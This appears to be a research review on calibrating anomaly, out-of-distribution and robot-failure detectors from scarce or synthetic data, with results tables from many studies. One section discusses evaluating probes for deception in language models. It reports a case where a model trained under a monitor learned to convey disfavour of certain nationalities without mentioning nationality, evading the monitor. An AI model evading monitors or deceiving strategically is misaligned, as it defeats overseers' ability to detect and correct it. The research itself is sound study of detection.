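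Fung and colleagues tested SWSA on 329 tasks. In each task, one bird species, flower species or industrial product was normal. The bird and flower anomalies were other species, and the industrial ones were real defects from two collections, MVTec-AD and VisA. SWSA had to choose among ten pretrained image networks, each of which scored images by their distance to the nearest normal examples. The researchers also tried selecting with random photographs from Tiny ImageNet, and simply using the largest network. The table gives the average AUROC of the selected networks on real anomalies:

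| Real anomalies | Largest network | Selected with Tiny ImageNet | Selected with diffusion | Selected with CutPaste | Best possible choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds, hardest other species | 0.653 | 0.674 | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.826 |
| Flowers, hardest other species | 0.956 | 0.966 | 0.967 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| MVTec-AD, hardest defect | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.670 | 0.678 | 0.785 |
| VisA, hardest defect | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.674 | 0.752 |
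| Birds, all other species | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.966 | 0.991 |
| Flowers, all other species | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.974 | 0.997 |
| MVTec-AD, all defects | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.717 | 0.757 |
| VisA, all defects | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.764 | 0.772 | 0.824 |

The paper reports in one place that SWSA selects the best model in seven of eight cases, and in another that it does so in six. The table supports six if we count a tie as a win and use the better of the two generators in each row. A user without real anomalies couldn't know which generator that was, and each one came first in only three rows.

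The success rate on individual tasks was much lower. With diffusion anomalies, SWSA picked the best of the ten networks in 129 of 329 tasks when the test used only the hardest anomalies, and in 173 when it used all of them. Random guessing would pick the best network in about 33 tasks, so the synthetic anomalies were informative.

Nearly all of that success was on birds and flowers. On the 27 industrial products, selecting with diffusion anomalies found the best network four times with the hardest defects and twice with all defects, about as often as choosing at random would. On MVTec-AD, using the largest network would have worked better than selecting one this way.

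Real defects are often small and local, such as a bent pin on a circuit board, and their features overlap with those of normal products. The diffusion method alters the whole image, so its anomalies look more like a different species than a damaged part. CutPaste makes local changes, and its anomalies lay closer to the real defects in feature space. A designer has to know roughly what the real anomalies will be like to choose between the two methods.

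### Whether the synthetic ranking matches the real one

Fung and colleagues also checked whether the synthetic AUROCs ranked all ten networks correctly. For birds and flowers with all other species as anomalies, the rank correlation was 0.87, which means that diffusion anomalies put 42 of the 45 pairs of networks in the same order as real anomalies did. With only the hardest bird species as anomalies, the correlation was 0.64, or 37 pairs. On the industrial datasets, the correlation was not statistically significant.

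The photographs from Tiny ImageNet were too easy to detect because they look nothing like an albatross or a circuit board. Nearly every network reached an AUROC of about 1.0, so tiny differences decided the ranking, and its correlation with the real ranking was close to zero. The scores were also far too optimistic, since even the best possible choice of network averaged only 0.826 on the hardest bird species. Such photographs can still be useful for training, as outlier exposure showed, but a good validation set has to contain outliers that some detectors miss.

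Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection Under Data Scarcity*, tested how difficult the stand-ins should be. A language model searched the technical literature for ways in which a product fails and wrote editing instructions for four levels of severity. An image editor then added the defects to photographs of good products. The researchers used the results to choose among versions of a defect detector for each MVTec-AD product, and measured how far the chosen version's AUROC on real defects fell short of the best version's:

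| Basis for the choice | Average shortfall | Shortfall on the worst product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single version for all products | 0.029 | 0.105 |
| Mildest synthetic defects | 0.016 | 0.043 |
| Most severe synthetic defects | 0.025 | 0.095 |
| All four levels together | 0.017 | 0.050 |

The first row is a demanding comparison because Pröll and colleagues used the real defects to find that version. The mildest stand-in defects were the most useful, though a mixture of all four levels did almost as well. Realism also helped, since in a smaller comparison simple hand-designed defects left a shortfall of 0.027, while defects from two image-editing methods left 0.010 and 0.011. The method didn't help with locating defects, probably because the edited areas were larger than real defects.

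Pröll and colleagues then applied the method to a hydropower turbine for which they had 190 photographs without defects and none with defects. The average AUROC on synthetic defects was 0.980, but only 0.867 for the mildest signs of cavitation, the damage that collapsing vapour bubbles cause. The researchers also generated images without defects to check whether the detectors were only reacting to traces of the editing. The detectors barely told these images apart from real photographs, with an AUROC of 0.583, which suggests that they weren't just detecting those traces. The researchers accept that they can't know how well the system detects real damage until some occurs, but they consider it ready for initial use under supervision.

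### Using stand-ins to set the threshold

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, set the alarm threshold using a fourth kind of stand-in: ordinary images that the classifier had labelled wrongly. They chose the threshold that best separated these images from ones it had labelled correctly. This requires no extra data, since any labelled validation set contains some misclassified images.

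They tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks that had an extra output for estimating their own confidence. The outliers were photographs of other objects and scenes. The detection error is the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate:

| Network | Threshold set on real outliers | Threshold set on misclassified images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| WideResNet | 9.7% | 10.6% |
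| VGG13 | 9.1% | 10.8% |

When the detector used the highest class probability instead of the extra output, the error rose by at most 0.6 percentage points. DeVries and Taylor call misclassified images a conservative stand-in because they always led to stricter thresholds than the best ones for real outliers. The stricter thresholds caught more outliers but also caused more false alarms, though the combined error doesn't show how many more.

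For a team that follows Guérin and colleagues in trying to catch the classifier's errors, misclassified images are examples of what it wants to detect. They are less reliable as stand-ins for novelty. Alice's classifier may have low confidence on a patch of dry grass that it mistakes for dirt, yet label lava as the target with complete confidence. A threshold that catches the grass would then miss the lava. A more accurate classifier also produces fewer misclassified images. The DenseNet got about 4% of its test images wrong, or around 440 out of 10,000, but a classifier with 99.9% accuracy would get only ten wrong.

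Setting the threshold on stand-ins also gives up direct control of the false alarm rate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set the thresholds for their CIFAR-10 detectors at the point where false alarms and misses were equally common on CIFAR-100. The false alarm rate was 20% for ODIN and 16% for SNGP, whereas the usual rule would have fixed it at 5%. ODIN still missed 17% of house numbers.

The detection rate on stand-ins is also an unreliable forecast of the detection rate on real novelties. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that its models usually had a perfect AUPR on validation sets with synthetic anomalies, but sometimes a low one on anomalies of an unknown kind. Its synthetic anomalies fill the empty regions around the training data so that the model learns to reject anything there. This is sensible for training, but it makes the validation test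 easy because the synthetic anomalies are not meant to resemble real ones.

Alice could still use her stand-ins to tune the detector for its threshold, by choosing the settings that catch the most stand-ins at her intended false alarm rate instead of those with the best AUROC. Mondal and colleagues' method allows this, although their experiments used AUROC. She would then have to set the threshold again on ordinary data she didn't use to choose the settings, so that the conformal guarantee still holds.

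## Thresholds tuned on one threat and tested on another

If Alice keeps the threshold she set on her stand-ins, it will suit hazards that score like them but may not suit others. In her two worlds from the start, ordinary scores average 0, far lava averages 4 and near lava averages 1, all with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose she gets examples of one kind of lava and picks the threshold that minimises the sum of the false alarm rate and the miss rate. Because the bell curves have equal widths, that threshold lies halfway between the average for ordinary scores and the average for that lava.

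| Tuned against | Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate, far lava | Detection rate, near lava |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (accept 95% of ordinary data) | 1.645 | 5% | 99% | 26% |
| Far lava | 2 | 2.3% | 98% | 16% |
| Near lava | 0.5 | 31% | Nearly 100% | 69% |

When Alice tunes the threshold on far lava, the false alarm rate falls by more than half, and the detector still catches 98% of far lava. But if the robot then meets near lava, the detector catches 16% of it, compared with 26% at the untuned threshold.

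Tuning against near lava also gives a poor threshold if the real lava is far, because the robot stops on 31% of ordinary cells for no benefit. Alice would notice this problem by counting false alarms on ordinary data. Stand-ins that are too easy to detect are more dangerous because they can cause misses, which she can't count for a hazard she has never seen.

### Nine threats and four tuning sets

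Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, ran a large-scale test of this problem on image classifiers. They used three ordinary datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers), two networks for each, and four scores: the classifier's confidence (MSP), the energy score, Mahalanobis distance, and a method that checks whether an image's features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features. That makes 24 monitors. Each monitor faced nine threats:

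- three sets of images from unfamiliar categories
- three changes to ordinary images (brightening, pixelation and blur)
- three adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the classifier misjudge it.

For each monitor and threat, they set a threshold on each of four tuning sets. The first contained only ordinary images. The others added examples of the target threat, examples of the other eight threats, or both. They then tested every threshold on new ordinary images and new examples of the target threat.

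In this experiment, an "unsafe" input is one that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not it is novel. A blurred cat that the classifier still recognises counts as safe, and rejecting it is a false alarm. This definition makes the ordinary tuning set more informative than Alice's. The classifiers were right on 73% to 93% of ordinary test images, so 7% to 27% of the ordinary images were labelled examples of what the monitor should reject. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a threshold works when the tuning data contain no failures.

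Dang and colleagues chose thresholds to maximise one of two measures. The g-mean is

√(detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)),

and F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. At first, F1 often led to a threshold that rejected everything, in 116 of 864 experiments. This can happen when errors dominate the tuning set. If 80% of the inputs are errors, rejecting all of them gives an F1 of 0.89. The g-mean of the same threshold is 0, because it accepts no correct predictions. For the main comparison, they repeated examples from the smaller group to make the two groups more even before maximising F1.

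Thresholds tuned on ordinary images plus the target threat ranked first on both measures. But adding the target threat made no significant difference when the tuning set already contained the other eight threats, because its examples were then a small part of a large pool.

The results were less clear for a designer who doesn't know the target. Adding the eight other threats to the ordinary images helped when the thresholds maximised F1 but hurt when they maximised g-mean. Dang and colleagues therefore took the better version of each approach and compared ordinary images alone, tuned for g-mean, with ordinary images plus the other threats, tuned for F1. Ordinary images alone gave better g-means on the test data (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰), and the F1 scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.2). The researchers advise using only ordinary data and tuning for g-mean when the threat is unknown.

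That p-value overstates the evidence. Its 216 cases involve only 24 monitors and nine threats, so they are far from independent. It also doesn't measure the size of the difference. And one threshold in the comparison was tuned for g-mean, the measure on which it ranked higher. The advice still has some support without that advantage, because thresholds set on ordinary data also ranked higher when both sets were tuned for g-mean.

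Dang and colleagues also tested the usual rule, a threshold that accepts a fixed 95% of correct predictions. It caused fewer false alarms than tuning for g-mean but scored worse on both g-mean and F1, even when the tuning set contained only ordinary images. So the labelled errors in the ordinary data were useful, at least for a team that cares about misses and false alarms roughly equally.

### Why pooling threats misplaces the threshold

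Alice's example shows that a threshold tuned on a pool of hazards can still miss most of the threat that matters. If eight of every nine hazards in her pool are far lava and one is near lava, the threshold that minimises the sum of the two error rates is 1.88. It catches 19% of near lava, compared with 16% when she left near lava out of the pool and 69% when she tuned on near lava alone. With equal shares of far and near lava, the best threshold is 1.17. The false alarm rate is then 12%, five times what she needs for far lava, and the detector still misses 57% of near lava.

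In Dang and colleagues' experiment, pooling also mixed in images that the classifier got right. The monitor can score brightened or blurred images as very unusual even when the classifier still recognises them, so some correct predictions have high scores. Adversarial attacks can cause errors on images that the monitor scores as almost ordinary, so some errors have low scores. The scores of correct and incorrect predictions therefore overlap, and the best threshold for the pool depends heavily on the measure.

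One of their cases shows this well. The monitor used Mahalanobis distance on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the target threat was FGSM, one of the adversarial attacks. The AUROC on the test data was 0.848 throughout, because only the threshold changed:

| Tuning set | Tuned for | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | g-mean | 91% | 32% |
| Ordinary and FGSM | g-mean | 88% | 29% |
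| Ordinary and the other eight threats | g-mean | 61% | 16% |
| Ordinary | F1 | 97% | 45% |
| Ordinary and FGSM | F1 | 91% | 32% |
| Ordinary and the other eight threats | F1 | 94% | 35% |

When Dang and colleagues tuned for g-mean, the unusual but correctly classified images in the pool raised the threshold, and the monitor missed 39% of the errors instead of 9%. The pool gave a better balance than ordinary images alone when they tuned for F1. They picked this case partly because the tuning sets gave such different results, so the typical difference is smaller. Ordinary data probably did well here because FGSM images closely resemble the originals.

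Dang and colleagues suggest that a pool of closely related threats might work better, such as several adversarial attacks for a system likely to face them. They did not test this, and it would require a safety analysis that identifies the right family of threats in advance.

### Earlier transfer tests

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) were more optimistic about tuning on outliers unlike those in the test. Their early paper, *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which has two settings. One is a temperature, a constant that divides the classifier's logits. The other is the size of a small change to the image that raises the classifier's confidence. This change tends to raise confidence more on ordinary images than on outliers, which separates the two further.

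For their main results, Liang and colleagues tuned both settings on 1,000 images from each outlier set and tested on the rest of the same set. In an appendix, they tuned on one set and tested on the others, and concluded that the choice of tuning set "appears to be unimportant". For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this was true of six of the seven sets, which all led to the same miss rates. The exception was LSUN, a set of scenes, when the researchers cropped the images instead of shrinking them:

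| Test outliers | Misses, tuned on any of the six | Misses, tuned on cropped LSUN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 7.5% | 14.9% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| iSUN (also scenes), shrunk | 6.3% | 12.6% |
| LSUN, cropped | 13.8% | 8.1% |

ODIN worked best on cropped LSUN with no change to the image, but leaving the shrunken images unchanged roughly doubled the misses on them. It still did much better than plain confidence, which missed 34% to 41% of these outliers. The agreement among the other six sets is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the sets had a lot in common. Two were random noise and three were photographs shrunk to the same size.

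The test also covered only ODIN's settings. Liang and colleagues set the threshold itself to accept 95% of ordinary images, so a misleading outlier set could not change the false alarm rate.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, made switching outlier sets a standard part of the test. Their procedure, OD-test, uses three datasets. The detector learns from ordinary data, the researchers set its threshold (and anything else that needs outliers) using one outlier set, and they test it on a different outlier set. Half of the test images are ordinary, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They tested each method on 308 dataset combinations.

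The clearest failure was a network trained directly to separate ordinary images from the first outlier set. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third. Two-dataset tests generally overrated most the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers. Lee and Kang later found the same pattern with more modern detectors. ODIN did best on larger, more realistic images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

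These accuracies depend on both the quality of the score and the choice of threshold, so a low accuracy doesn't prove that the threshold was at fault. They do show how well the score and threshold together handle outliers they weren't tuned for. The detectors are old and the images small by today's standards, so the test procedure is now more useful than the results.

### One threshold for every test set

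Most benchmarks since then have still treated each pair of ordinary and outlier datasets as a separate problem, so a detector's threshold can change from one outlier set to the next. To avoid this, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting the threshold once, on either ordinary data or outliers left out of the final test, and using it on every test set.

Differences between outlier sets are much easier to see with a fixed threshold. Replacing ODIN's usual threshold with one tuned against CIFAR-100 cut its miss rate by 34 percentage points on house numbers but by less than 4 on Tiny ImageNet.

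Dang and colleagues' best result also looks better than it should because the threshold changed with the threat. Tuning on the target threat gave every monitor nine thresholds, one for each threat, but a system that might face any of the nine would need a single threshold. Their test does not show which tuning set would give the best single threshold for all nine threats. The pool might do better in that comparison, because it would contain the same mix of threats as the test.

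Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also propose a metric for how easy it is to place a detector's threshold. It averages the false alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so a detector does well if it scores ordinary inputs near 0 and outliers near 1. Two detectors with a perfect AUROC can differ greatly on this metric if one leaves a much wider gap between the two groups' scores. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN had the higher AUROC (99.1% against 97.4% for SNGP), but SNGP did better on the new metric. The researchers acknowledge that the metric depends on how the scores are scaled. Squaring every score would change the result without changing which inputs a detector can separate. A new hazard may also score close to ordinary inputs even if the test outliers scored far from them.

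### When nobody can confirm the examples

In all these tests, researchers knew which images were outliers or errors. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider detectors for strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to achieve something. A common design is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and scores each response. Testing a probe requires responses that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have them.

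Some apparent deception may be a habit. Other researchers trained a model by rewarding it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. This could be deliberate concealment or just a habit that training reinforced. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the monitor can detect.

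Other examples may be fiction. MASK, a test of honesty in language models, includes a scene in which a Secret Service agent hides a possible security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance, but it also described the agent's posture and voice, as in a short story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often named AI researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. The question itself may have raised the suspicion, so this doesn't prove that the model treated the scene as fiction from the start.

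A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to talk out of that identity. Smith and colleagues define a model's beliefs by what best predicts its behaviour. If the prompt changed Gemini's beliefs in this sense, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake, and a researcher who labelled it a lie would be tuning the detector on the wrong kind of statement.

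They considered labelling deception using the plans to deceive that models sometimes write out before they answer. This is easy, but it counts any unwritten deception as honest, so the probe may learn to detect talk of deception instead of deception itself. They also considered records of models acting on their own. These give better evidence, because actions can contradict words, but they leave more room for innocent explanations. The models of the time may not have deceived anyone strategically in such settings at all.

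A team could still set a probe's threshold on role-play and hope that it works on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can test whether it does, though they don't say it would fail. A company would want evidence that the detector works before pausing a deployment because of an alarm. Alice has no examples of lava either, but she is better off in one respect, because she would recognise lava if the robot stopped in front of it.

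### Revising the threshold as people label cases

If people can recognise hazards when they see them, the threshold can improve during use. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, propose a system for settings such as medical scans, where an expert can examine whatever the detector flags. (The "false positives" of the title are missed outliers, because the paper counts ordinary inputs as positive.)

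The system starts by flagging everything, so the expert labels every input and the detector misses nothing. As labelled outliers accumulate, the system estimates the miss rate at each possible threshold, adds a safety margin for chance, and moves to the highest threshold that satisfies

estimated miss rate + margin ≤ α,

where α is the highest miss rate the designer will accept. A higher threshold means less work for the expert. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of labelled outliers, and it allows for the fact that the system checks its estimate again after every input. If the outliers keep coming from the same distribution, the miss rate stays below α with a chosen level of confidence once the system has enough labelled outliers to work with. Alice could never get such a guarantee from ordinary data.

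It takes patience. In simulations with α = 5%, the researchers counted how many inputs the expert had to label before the system could safely let any through:

| Share of outliers in the stream | Inputs labelled first | Outliers among them, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |

The system needed about 354 outliers each time. If one input in 10,000 were an outlier, finding that many would mean labelling about 3.5 million inputs. Lowering α to 1% would require roughly 25 times as many. These simulations also used a smaller margin than the proof requires and a nominal confidence of only 80%, so the full guarantee would take even longer.

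The guarantee no longer holds when the outliers change. Old labels then make the estimated miss rate too low, and new ones can take a long time to correct it. Vishwakarma and colleagues reduce the delay by using only the most recent labelled outliers. A short window reveals the change sooner, but with fewer labels the margin stays wide, so the expert has to look at more ordinary inputs. The most cautious version goes back to flagging everything as soon as it detects a change, but it can still miss too many outliers between the change and its detection.

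*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) retrains the score as well as the threshold. It uses the labelled outliers to train a small network on the classifier's features, so that the score gets better at separating the outliers the system meets. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and unchanging outliers, it eventually let many more ordinary images through than a system that adjusted only the threshold, while keeping the miss rate below 5%.

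A system that specialises in past outliers can miss too many new ones. When the outliers changed from far to near, the miss rate rose above the limit until the system adapted. A change from near to far did not push it above the limit, as Alice's example would suggest. When the outliers switched from photographs of scenes to CIFAR-100, retraining the score made the initial violation worse than adjusting the threshold alone, although the system recovered quickly. Yamada and colleagues assume that the experts' labels are correct, and they prove their guarantee for a more careful version of the method than the one they tested.

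Both systems ask the expert to label some randomly chosen inputs that the detector did not flag, because labelling only flagged inputs would hide the detector's misses. Suppose Alice uses her original threshold of 1.645 on near lava, and people label only the cells that raise an alarm. Out of 1,000 lava cells, about 260 are labelled and 740 pass as ordinary terrain. The record includes only the lava cells that the detector caught, so the recorded detection rate is 100%. The labelled lava cells have an average score of 2.25, although the true average for near lava is 1, so the hazard also looks easier to detect than it is.

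Using those labels to revise the threshold can lower the detection rate. If Alice resets the threshold to catch 95% of the newly labelled lava, it rises slightly and the true detection rate falls from 26% to 25%. The lava she now misses is absent from the next batch of labels. After ten such revisions, the true rate is 16%, though each revision seemed to catch 95%. People will notice some misses without the labels, such as when a robot drives into lava, but a wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed for years.

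Randomly checking unflagged inputs corrects the estimated detection rate. In their experiments, both groups of researchers had the expert label 20% of these inputs. About 148 of Alice's 740 missed lava cells would then receive a label. The system counts each labeled cell five times, because it represents about five missed cells, which brings the estimate back to about 26%.

When hazards are rare, nearly all of this checking is spent on ordinary inputs. If Alice's 1,000 lava cells are spread over a million inputs, checking 20% of the unflagged ones takes about 190,000 labels to find those 148. Checking 1% takes only about 9,500 labels, but it finds only about seven lava cells. Finding one more or one fewer would change the estimated number of misses by 100.

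## Robot policies calibrated on successful runs

Anyone who watches a robot arm try to fold a towel can tell afterwards whether it succeeded. Successful runs are therefore easy to collect and label, while failures can break things and take too many forms to list. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups set alarm thresholds using only successful runs, then tested the detectors on failed runs.

In these studies, people demonstrate a task, and a neural network called a policy learns to choose similar movements for the robot based on camera images and joint positions. A detector runs alongside the policy and scores every step.

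### From single steps to whole runs

Suppose 5% of ordinary steps exceed the threshold, and a run lasts 100 steps. If the steps were independent, 99.4% of successful runs (1 − 0.95^100) would raise at least one false alarm. Real steps resemble their neighbours, which lowers that figure, but it would usually still be far above 5%.

A much stricter threshold for each step would be hard to set. To limit false alarms to 5% of runs, Alice would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 2,000 per step. The conformal rule would then require about 2,000 independent calibration steps, and a few dozen runs don't provide that many because neighbouring steps are nearly identical.

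One remedy is to represent each run by its highest score at any step and apply the conformal rule to those peaks. With 19 successful runs, setting the threshold at the highest peak gives a false alarm rate of 5% per run. This holds however the steps within a run depend on each other, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

A constant threshold has a weakness when scores rise and fall during a task. If ordinary scores are around 1 while the arm reaches for an object and around 5 while it grasps it, the threshold has to be above 5, and a score of 4 during the reach goes unnoticed. The other remedy is a band, a threshold that changes over time:

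threshold at step t = μ_t + h × s(t).

Building the band takes two groups of successful runs:

1. Average the first group's scores at each step to get μ_t.
2. Choose s(t), the relative width of the band at each step. It can be constant, or larger where successful runs differ more.
3. For each run in the second group, find the largest value of (score − μ_t)/s(t) at any step.
4. Set h to the level that 95% of those values stay below.

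Because step 3 takes the largest deviation in each run, the 5% again applies to whole runs. But the band depends on timing. A slow but successful run may reach the grasp after most runs have finished it, so it scores 5 when the average is back at 1. Unless the band is wide enough to allow for that, the slow run raises a false alarm.

### FAIL-Detect

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, combined such a band with scores that need only successful demonstrations. They call the method FAIL-Detect and tried seven scores with it. Their formula for step 3 subtracts in the opposite order, presumably because of a misprint.

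The best-performing novelty score, logpZO, uses a network that learns to turn ordinary observations into noise from a standard normal distribution. The score is the sum of the squared noise values. In one of the simulated tasks, an observation consists of 274 numbers, so if the network has learned perfectly, an ordinary observation should score about 274. Unfamiliar observations tend to score higher.

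The simulated tasks included putting a square nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. A real two-armed robot folded a towel, or picked up a fallen cup and wiped up the spill. Xu and colleagues tested each task under both ordinary and changed conditions, and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5% on successful runs.

They report an average best balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. If 5% of successful runs raised false alarms, as intended, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean catching 57% of the failures.

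These "best" averages are too optimistic for a team without failures. Each one uses whichever candidate score did best in each test, which a team can identify only with labelled failures. In simulation, logpZO was the most accurate in 9 or 10 of 16 comparisons (the paper gives both figures), so a team that had chosen it beforehand would have done worse than the average suggests.

Other researchers have since tested logpZO on tasks that were not used to select it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reports an average balanced accuracy of 69% on five tasks, ranging from 55% for pushing a T-shaped block to 92% for pushing a chair. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 64% over three sets of tests. Two of these used a model pretrained on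 many tasks, and the third used a simple policy trained only to push the T-shaped block. Even the 69% relied partly on failures, because the 2025 study chose each detector's type of threshold by its results on the test tasks.

### When the setting changes

In simulation, Xu and colleagues moved the camera up 10 centimetres partway through a run, and bands from ordinary runs still worked well. On the real robot, one test started with a crumpled towel beside a blue spatula the robot had never seen, and another had it wipe the spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. In these tests, however, most detectors did worse with bands from ordinary runs, and some flagged almost every success.

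This is consistent with the conformal guarantee, which covers only successes exchangeable with the calibration runs. The robot often succeeded slowly or jerkily in the new settings, and Xu and colleagues suggest that such runs should perhaps count as failures. That may be right when the robot nearly dropped the cup. But if a team reclassifies every awkward success as a failure after seeing an alarm, it can no longer measure its false alarm rate.

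Their other solution was to recalibrate on successful runs from the new setting. For the crumpled towel, they had 17 such runs and used 13 to set the width of the band. A 5% guarantee requires at least 19 runs, and the lowest rate they could guarantee with 13 is 1 in 14, or about 7%.

Recalibration also changes the problem, because it gives the team real failures to test on. The robot succeeded in about 60% of runs with the crumpled towel, so collecting 17 successes would take about 28 attempts. About 11 of those would be failures, which it would be wasteful to discard.

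### Failing in familiar conditions

A robot can fail in familiar conditions and succeed in new ones. In a 2026 study by Römer and colleagues, a policy for pushing a T-shaped block succeeded in only 20% of runs, although the conditions were the same as in training. In three real-world tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, the background contained new objects, including fruit and a pan, but the robot still succeeded in 85 of 152 runs.

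A perfect novelty detector would have detected failures no better than chance in both tests, with a balanced accuracy of 50%. It would have flagged none of the block-pushing runs, missing every failure, and all 152 runs with new objects, including the 85 that succeeded.

Römer and colleagues instead measure how much two separately fine-tuned copies of the policy disagree about what to do next. An unfamiliar pan affects this measure only if it changes the actions the copies propose. For each task, they set a constant threshold that peak disagreement stayed below in 90% of successful runs, using 20 runs in simulation and 10 on the real robot.

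The detector's balanced accuracy was 64% on the block-pushing task, where four other detectors scored between 50% and 55%. Over all the tests, its balanced accuracy averaged 72% and it flagged 19% of successes, which implies that it caught about 63% of failures. The false alarm rate was about twice the intended rate, probably because most of the test runs took place in changed conditions.

The same arithmetic implies that logpZO detected about 70% of failures, but it also flagged 42% of successful runs. The new score missed somewhat more failures than logpZO, and its advantage came entirely from fewer false alarms. A team whose robot could injure someone might reasonably prefer logpZO, or lower the threshold on the new score.

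FIPER (Römer et al., 2025) combines two scores to try to distinguish failure from novelty. One measures how unfamiliar the recent observations are, and the other measures the spread of many plans sampled from the policy. The detector raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds, so the robot can continue past an unfamiliar object if its plans remain consistent.

With thresholds set separately for each step, this rule caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successes. When either score could trigger an alarm, the detector caught essentially every failure but flagged 95% of successes. The researchers had set the false-alarm rate at each step between 1% and 10%, so false alarms accumulated roughly as the calculation for 100 steps predicts.

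### A constant threshold or a band?

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, compared both remedies on surgical tasks. In simulation, the robot picked up a needle or placed a ring over a post. In physical tests, a surgical robot pulled back artificial tissue or inserted a shunt (a small tube). Their detector learns how the camera view normally changes in response to the robot's commands and scores departures from that pattern.

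They calibrated it on 19 successful runs per task, then tested it on 80 new successes and 320 failures. A fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist each had their own scores and thresholds. The table sets their results beside FIPER's:

| Test | Threshold | Successes flagged | Failures caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FIPER | Separate for each step | 35% | 91% |
| FIPER | Constant | 13% | 59% |
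| FIPER | Band | 16% | 72% |
| Surgery, wrist camera | Constant | 2.5% | 95.6% |
| Surgery, wrist camera | Band | 0% | 87.5% |
| Surgery, fixed camera | Constant | 0% | 46.2% |
| Surgery, fixed camera | Band | 5% | 50.6% |

The band caught more failures than the constant threshold in FIPER's tests but fewer with the surgical robot's wrist camera. These results don't provide a rule for choosing between them, and a team with only successful runs couldn't tell which would catch more failures on its own task.

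FIPER's false alarm rates are higher than planned. The researchers averaged over targets from 1% to 10%, so the constant threshold and the band should have flagged at most 5.5% of ordinary successes. The tests included successes in changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also trained one of the scores on the same runs they used to calibrate its threshold, and they acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate runs.

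The FIPER paper recommends the per-step threshold because it did best on a measure that rewards early alarms. It raised alarms after 30% of the maximum run length on average, compared with 45% for the constant threshold and 47% for the band. But that choice relied on the failed test runs, and the per-step threshold is the only one of the three without a guarantee for whole runs.

A detector that raises alarms late can also look more useful than it is. STAC, an earlier detector, adds up inconsistencies in the robot's plans over a run and compares the total with a constant threshold. In Xu and colleagues' test, the robot needed an average of 151 steps to put the nut on the peg, but STAC's average alarm came at step 352. With a band instead of the constant threshold, the average alarm came at step 119. Failed runs often continue until time runs out, so an accumulating score can cross its threshold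 only because the run is long, and a time limit would detect those failures just as well.

The band improved STAC's accuracy in only five of eight tests. In one test of putting a can in a bin, a weighted average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs left unflagged fell from 26% to 5%. However, the alarms came earlier in all eight tests.

### Which failures the surgical detector caught

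Huang and colleagues sorted their 320 failures into 20 modes and four broader kinds. With the constant thresholds, the detection rates were:

| Failures | Wrist camera | Fixed camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grasping, such as a dropped or loosely held needle | 96.7% | 24.4% |
| Position, such as a ring not lined up with its post | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| Disturbances, such as slipping objects or moved tissue | 98.8% | 77.5% |
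| Sensing and movement, such as blood on the lens | 99.0% | 55.0% |

The wrist camera has a closer view of the instrument tip, where most of these failures begin. Training the detector with four random seeds gave an average wrist-camera detection rate of 93.4% and a false alarm rate of 4.7%, so the seed behind the main result was slightly lucky.

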